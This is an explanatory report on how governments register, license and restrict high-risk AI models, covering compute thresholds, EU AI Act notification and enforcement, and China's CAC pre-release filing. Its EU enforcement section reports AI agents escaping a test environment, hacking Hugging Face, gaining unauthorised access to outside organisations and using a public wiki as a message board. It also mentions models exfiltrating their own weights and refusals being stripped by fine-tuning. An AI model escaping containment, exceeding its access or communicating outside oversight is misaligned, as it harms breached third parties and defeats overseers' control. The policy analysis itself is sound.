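# Registering and licensing AI models with high-risk capabilities

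## What registering, licensing and restricting AI models mean

Registration, licensing and access restriction are ways for a government to oversee AI models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or do harm on a similar scale. A government uses registration to find out which models exist and who makes them. Licensing makes it unlawful to take a certain step, such as training or releasing a model, without official permission. Access restriction limits who may use a model. Laws and bills combine these in various ways, and a measure labelled as one sometimes works like another.

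Regulating AI models themselves is a recent idea. Until late 2022, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), lawmakers mostly focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software or self-driving cars, where the responsible firm was easy to find. After ChatGPT, many products could be built on a single general-purpose model, and most information about its abilities stayed inside the company that built it.

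### Frontier models and training compute

Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term more narrowly, for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The researchers wrote "could" because they wanted rules that apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Governments use other names for roughly the same class of models, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares. The term is "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

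Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have usually regulated by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that most AI-specific thresholds up to January 2025 used this measure. A developer can estimate training compute from hardware records, or from the model's design before training starts.

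For many large language models there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines on the AI Act:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 2023 executive order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,300 times as much.

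The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. It also doesn't settle what else counts toward total training compute. The Commission wants providers of the largest models to include fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even samples they later discard. The total excludes testing and experiments that only inform the engineers. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%.

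The research group Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One criticism of compute thresholds is that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when compute grows this fast.

### Capability bands

Extra rules can instead depend on what a model can do. A capability band is a range of ability in one dangerous field at which extra rules begin. The term is a working label, not a statutory one. In cybersecurity, a model would fall inside any sensible band if it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Explaining a well-known flaw to a student would not be enough. In biology, the band might begin where a model lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, an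 example from Anderljung and colleagues.

A model's capability band does not always match the compute used to train it. A general-purpose model may reach the cyber band but stay below the biology band, while a small model trained on genetic sequences may reach the biology band with a small fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs. Bands are also hard to measure, because someone has to test for the ability and a weak test will miss it. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) considered existing tests too immature to decide which models a law should cover. For high-risk fields, they relied on a lower compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP, combined with evidence that the model had trained mainly on data from the field or made harm there easier. They took the number from the 2023 executive order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

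### Four instruments

Registration is the lightest instrument. A developer must give the regulator specified information about itself or its model and keep it current, but the regulator does not decide whether the model is released. The state learns who is building what, at what scale, and what the developers' own tests found, but it can stop very little. A developer that fails to register or files false information faces fines. In some designs, businesses also face penalties for using an unregistered model, so its developer loses customers.

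Hadfield would also let the government suspend a registration, a power she describes as an "off-switch". Buyers' software might check the register each time it called a model, so a suspension could halt use quickly. A register with that power looks a lot like a licence, except that nobody judges the model before it goes on the list.

Notification requires less paperwork than registration. The developer only has to tell the regulator once that a model has met a legal threshold, and has two weeks to do so under the AI Act. The state learns that the model exists and who is responsible for it. The notice itself does not stop the developer from doing anything, but notification tends to have greater consequences than registration because heavier duties begin at the same threshold. In the EU, the provider must then evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks. The European Commission can order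 a recall from the market, and from 2 August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When approval is required before release, a model stays off the market until a regulator has reviewed evidence of its safety and approved it. Using aviation, drug and nuclear licensing as examples, Mark and Scher (2025) describe in *Governing AI R&D* a requirement that companies show safety through extensive testing, analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model and how. The regulator therefore learns far more than it would from a register, and the developer has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the approval. The regulator can refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw approval later. Releasing a model without approval is unlawful even if the model never harms anyone, and the developer risks fines and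 exclusion from the market.

Access restriction is harder to classify because its force depends on who imposes it. A developer may offer a model only to people or organisations it has vetted. A user who breaks the developer's terms loses the account, and the state may never find out. A government can cut off access to a product that people already rely on without first showing that its maker broke a rule, and a developer that defies the order faces whatever penalties the underlying law provides. Neither kind of restriction works on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because there is no single point at which to shut off access.

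Dean Ball, a policy writer who had earlier joined the White House science office, reported in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US administration had revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, in 2026 over security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, he wrote, appeared to be limited that year to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball argued that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become licensing in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to the lack of rules in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which describes officials regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Both accounts come from participants in the policy fight, but they agree that even a very strong restriction can leave developers unsure what would lift it.

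### What a licence can attach to

"Licensing AI" can mean at least four things, depending on whether the permission belongs to a developer, a model, an activity or a user.

A developer's licence covers the firm and therefore everything it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier statutes should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses, though their argument is about regulation in general and not for licences. Ball gave one reason earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025): companies now do so much further training on top of a base model that "the model" is not a stable unit for the law to regulate. However, a rule for large firms misses a small laboratory with a dangerous specialised model.

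Licensing the model covers that laboratory, provided the threshold is right, but it is then hard to say when an altered model becomes a new one. McKernon and colleagues note that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it appeared in 2020, and that by 2024 at least fifty could go under the name. For a register, they proposed letting developers group versions into families and asking for a full new entry when a version exceeds its family's previous best by some margin, for example 20% in size, training data or compute.

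Mark and Scher also distinguish between permission to train a model, permission to publish its weights, and permission to offer it through an API, which lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's computers. A state that controls only public release has no control over a model that is stolen before release or that its developer uses internally.

The last possibility is to license the user. The US Federal Select Agent Program does this for dangerous pathogens and toxins. People who possess or transfer the listed agents must in most cases register, go through a security risk assessment and accept inspections. The same approach to AI would make a capable biology model available only to laboratories that had passed the checks.

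### The licensing proposal of 2023

Licensing was already under discussion in Washington in May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. A later paper by Anderljung and colleagues worked out the idea in detail. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of AI's uses would fall short.

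One concern was that dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute, but particular skills had seemed to improve suddenly, though other researchers disputed this. Users also kept finding abilities after release that the developers had missed. For instance, simply asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems.

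Deployed models are also hard to control. Users have found prompts that get around safeguards, and developers cannot simply remove risky capabilities, because the same capability often has both good and bad uses.

The third problem was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one was cheap, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week copies were on public websites.

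Together, these points favour acting early, since a fine cannot bring back copied model weights. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested requiring a licence for wide deployment, and possibly another for development. The development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began.

They proposed licensing as one option alongside safety standards, reporting duties and ordinary enforcement, and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities where other approaches looked inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 needed licensing. They also worried that early rules would become fixed while the science was still immature, favour established companies and require more expertise than regulators had.

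In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible. According to the accompanying Stanford HAI brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing before release, which would take months if not years to set up, and it may burden small developers most. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recommended a principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in the United Kingdom, a more flexible approach than in Anderljung's earlier work.

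### The register proposal of 2024

In July 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models, reasoning that a government can start by finding out what models exist even if nobody yet knows what a safe one looks like. Hadfield also co-wrote the licensing paper, so the groups behind the two proposals overlapped. In September 2024, McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield published a full design for such a registry.

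Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, and would check or update the entry twice a year. An entry would record:

- the developer's legal identity and contact details;
- the model's size, training compute, and the amount and type of its training data;
- a general description of its architecture, and whether its weights or code are open;
- the compute capacity of the hardware behind it, and the security around the model;
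- what the model is for, which evaluations the developer ran and what they found;
- how the developer watches for problems after release.

The list excludes the locations of data centres because they could help an attacker. Most of the other information would remain confidential, but buyers could use a public section to check that a model had an entry.

The proposed register has four purposes: monitoring the technology, helping regulators enforce rules against particular models, supplying evidence for new rules, and building technical expertise inside government. The proposal leaves out licences and compulsory tests on the ground that the standards for them did not yet exist. This keeps the burden on developers low, but the government learns only about what they chose to test. A company that never tested whether its model could help someone work with pathogens would have nothing to report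 about that risk.

The proposed thresholds are now dated. Apart from the lower threshold for high-risk fields, they were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters to exclude every model released before January 2024. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is five times the compute threshold. The law has also changed. President Trump repealed the 2023 executive order, including its reporting requirements, in January 2025. In February 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States still had no registration regime specifically for AI. Later that year, ARI counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

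### Questions to ask of each regime

Since names are a poor guide to how a measure works, it helps to put the same questions to each one.

- Who is covered? The test may be compute, capability, the size of the company or money spent. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a training cost of $100 million.
- What must the developer hand over, and does it include test results or only a name and a number?
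- Who decides? It may be a regulator, a private assessor, the developer itself, or nobody.
- What can that decision stop? Blocking a training run, blocking a release and cutting off particular users are very different powers.
- What recourse does the developer have? Mark and Scher expect due-process challenges to US approval rules to be a minor obstacle, but they advise regulators to spell out what a developer is entitled to, and from what moment. Without that, a company refused permission may not know what it can appeal.

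## The European Union: notifying regulators of the most capable models

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers (companies that develop a model and put it on the market) of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission about them and manage their risks, but do not need permission to release them. The rules cover any provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority over this part of the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

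### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

A model has to pass two tests before the special rules apply. First, it must be a general-purpose model, able to do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a quick check, which is whether the model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

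The model must also present "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive cyber work, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The EU law also relies on compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 200 billion parameters slightly exceeds this threshold after training on 8.5 trillion tokens. The threshold is a tenth of the general one in the 2023 US executive order.

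The threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. More and more models will therefore cross the threshold without being near the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold or add capability benchmarks through secondary legislation. Until it does, providers of less capable models above the threshold have to argue that their models should not be classed with the most advanced.

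### The two-week notice

According to the legal text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks start when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. Since companies plan and reserve computing power well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice may be due months before the model is finished. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep counting, because later training could push the total over the threshold.

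The notice is short and consists mainly of the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would also have collected evaluation results and details of security arrangements. Under the AI Act, the Commission gets such information later, through providers' other duties and its own requests.

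A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should send actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. The Commission then weighs this information against how far the model exceeds the threshold.

A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as part of managing the risk. This seems right for models that could help with weapons or hacking, because a working filter can later fail, and the model still has the ability that the filter was blocking.

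Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, let it see the file and hear its response. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end once the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation below the threshold

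A threshold based on compute alone would miss some capable models. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model could therefore be very capable and still fall below 10²⁵ FLOP.

To deal with such cases, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, in its original 2024 wording, has these criteria:

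- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it;
- the number of registered end users.

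The European Commission notes elsewhere that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The list sets no capability level for cyber or biological work. It covers both a model's abilities and how widely it is used, so a model might qualify partly because many businesses depend on it.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. That provider risks a fine, and its duties apply from the date the model met the legal condition.

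The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list mainly informs the public. A provider's duties begin when its model meets the legal condition or when the provider learns that the model has been designated, whether or not the model is on the list. It is unclear whether the Commission had published any entries by early December 2026, or how many notices it had received.

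The Act also sets up a separate EU database of high-risk AI systems, which lists products by use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must enter a system before selling it. A recruitment tool could be in the database while the language model it runs on belongs on the Commission's list. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

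All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Systemic risk adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
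- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Open-weight models are not exempt from any of these requirements. Reportable incidents include cyberattacks on the model or its infrastructure, and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

The duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. Any later changes the same provider makes, including fine-tuning, count as further development of the same model. This avoids having to decide when an update has become a new model, but one notice may cover versions with quite different abilities.

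The Act does not specify how a company should test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

A company that follows the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk. The framework must also assign responsibility for that risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

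Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to deal with the Commission. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and may take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign, or opts out of a chapter, has to show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may send them more requests for information and model access.

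Even so, following the Code does not prove compliance. Only European technical standards written for the purpose will create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

### Narrow models and modified models

A model can pass the quick check without being general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech. It passes because it produces text and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Models that only play chess or predict the weather aren't general-purpose either, however much compute they use.

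None of the Commission's examples comes from biology, but by the same reasoning a model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside the rules, even if it could help design a pathogen. The Commission could not bring it in by designation, because designation also applies only to general-purpose models. A hacking model built on a general language model would be easier to cover, as long as it kept its broader abilities.

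The other difficult case is a company that modifies someone else's model. Treating every such company as a provider would extend the obligations to thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. Under the Commission's working rule, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A firm that adapts a model becomes the provider if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the cut-off is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cut-off is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

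Above the cut-off, anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the changes and the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

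How dangerous a modification is depends little on its size, though. Removing a model's trained refusals takes very little compute, usually far below the one-third threshold. That threshold is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission therefore has some room to act against a small but harmful modification. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

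### Enforcement since August 2026

A company can send its notice and release the model before it hears back. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, and the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for resolving problems. These talks may still influence a release.

The Commission's formal powers mostly come into play afterwards. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article.

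| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A restriction limits how a provider offers the model in Europe. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers customers who already have the model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, either a withdrawal or a recall would effectively switch it off for European users. Neither could retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before issuing an order, and if the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

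On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Cornelißen says the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The immediate reason was a series of incidents involving AI agents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

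Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and whether newer models were harder to monitor. No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December 2026.

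The incidents may also test how far the Act extends. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin's outlet said this puts testing beyond the Act.

The Commission could argue the opposite. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run, and internal use can count as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. These arguments are strongest for a model that customers already use, and weaker for a prototype that escapes from a test and is never released by its developer.

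### Objections from industry and from safety groups

Industry's main complaint is that the Code goes further than the law. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

The Commission replies that signing is voluntary and that a company may comply in another way if it can show that its measures are adequate. This answers the legal point better than the practical one, because a company that doesn't sign faces more questions and the Commission judges its answers against the Code.

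Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A provider estimates its own compute, runs its own evaluations and decides when an event is serious enough to report. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, raised this objection in an open letter that Uuk summarises.

The Act lets the Commission test a model itself or bring in independent experts to do so, and fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. By 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

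It is less certain that the Commission can do this for every major model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Incident reporting shows the difficulty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The open letter called on the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' compute figures and evaluation results.

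## China: filing a model before it is offered to the public

A company in China generally cannot offer a chatbot or image generator to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has accepted a filing for it. In the EU, a company can notify the regulator and release its model without waiting for an answer. The Chinese system therefore gives some idea of how requiring official clearance before release works at scale, although its main purpose is to control what people read and see.

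### Which services must file

The CAC and six other agencies issued the rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. An English translation appears in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API.

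Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Internet rules from 2018 use similar wording and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, apply to forums, blogs, chat rooms and public accounts, where people can spread opinions or organise.

The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public, but the final text required one only for services that can influence public opinion (Library of Congress, 2023). The change may have mattered less than it seems, because the duty generally applied to all public-facing generative AI products, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Between April and June 2024, its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process.

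Article 17 has no threshold for training compute, model size or capability. A mediocre public chatbot has to go through the process, while a far more capable model that a company uses only internally does not.

### The documents and the review

Filing began as a simple register under rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. A company had ten working days after launching a service to report its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The Interim Measures refer to that procedure, so as written, they allow a company to launch a chatbot before filing.

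In practice, regulators set up a second, much stricter process for generative AI. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow. Both processes still exist, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement for generative products.

The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, the company's documents include:

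- a report on its own security assessment;
- its service agreement with users;
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- the questions it used to test the model.

The company also creates test accounts so that the provincial internet regulator can try the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies run these tests for the CAC. If the model's answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes it and tries again, sometimes several times.

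The provincial office passes the filing to the CAC, which publishes a filing number once the service has cleared, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices do their own testing or only forward the documents. Procedures also changed from month to month, so companies could not rely on one another's experience.

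### What the national standard tests

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 supports the filing process and contains much of the detail. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven individual rights such as privacy. The last two are seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

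A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each of the first 17 risks and 20 or more for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can divide the remaining 870 among the risks as it likes. It must update the set at least monthly.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
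| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so a company cannot pass by filtering a bad model's answers. It also cannot train the model to avoid every sensitive subject, because the model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

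These tests would be a poor way to judge a model that might help someone make a weapon. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but one correct answer about making a pathogen more contagious could be too many. The tests also measure how often a model produces prohibited content, not how much it could help a skilled attacker.

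None of the 31 risks is a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, design biological weapons or escape human control. The categories for terrorism and illegal content might cover some requests for dangerous instructions, but a model could answer all of those requests acceptably and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

The standard includes some technical security requirements, such as checking for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

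### Registration in name, approval in practice

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but scholars have disagreed about whether the system is really a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. But Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

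Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan's view of the full filing, since regulators can test a public service before its release and keep it offline. Officials themselves sometimes call this approval. At a press conference in July 2026, reported in 千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026), Beijing's internet regulator said the central authority had "approved" the filings of phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao. In practice, the full filing amounts to approval before release, although the decision covers a service offered to the public and not every use of the underlying model.

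Nobody outside the government knows how often the CAC turns companies down, because it publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process. That share is weak evidence of how often the CAC refuses, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

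Repeated rounds of testing may be worse for a company than a refusal, since the company might have no formal decision to challenge. Most companies appear to get through faster. In Beijing, officials had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026, partly through one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also has four "service stations" that check companies' documents before they apply. The average doesn't show how long the slowest cases take or how much time companies spend preparing.

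The penalties come mostly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. If a service is based abroad, the CAC can ask other authorities to take technical measures, which could mean blocking the service.

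Public enforcement figures rarely separate missing filings from other violations. According to an analysis by two Chinese lawyers, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT in July 2023 because they lacked permits. The store cited earlier rules on synthetic media because the Interim Measures were not yet in force.

In 2026 the CAC ran a national campaign against abuses of AI. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, the first phase led to action against more than 14,000 AI products. In Beijing, this included removing 57 apps and 2,337 accounts. The campaign also dealt with illegal content, so these figures are not a count of products launched without clearance.

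### A lighter track for applications

An application that directly calls a model already on the list does not need the full filing. Its provider registers it with the local internet regulator instead. A company that built a travel assistant on another company's filed model, for example, could register this way. Once the product is online, the provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

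A business that fine-tunes an existing model or runs its own copy needs the full filing rather than the lighter track, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by AppInChina, a company that sells compliance services. This is stricter than the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 105 applications or functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

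The CAC accepted 497 full filings in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full review to a smaller group of high-risk models. It has since cleared many more services, with provincial offices and service stations sharing the work and companies doing some of the testing themselves. Beijing plans a trial in which its service stations would handle the lighter registrations and the city would check a sample.

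This is good evidence that a government can require clearance for hundreds of AI services a year while new ones keep reaching the market. It is much weaker evidence that a government could judge dangerous capabilities at the same pace. Checking answers against a list of prohibited topics is fairly routine, while finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes specialists, realistic test systems and probably more time. But a regime aimed only at the most capable models would have far fewer to examine.

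According to the notice, only one service changed its filing details in September and October 2026. Companies revise their models far more often than that, so most revisions probably do not reopen the filing. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, and regulators may continue to talk to the company. But a model could still become considerably more capable without another official review before the new version is released.

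### Internal use, research and open weights

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model to find software vulnerabilities and use it internally without filing. The exemption also seems to cover a biology model available only to the laboratory's own researchers. Other laws might apply, but the CAC would not learn of either model through this filing system.

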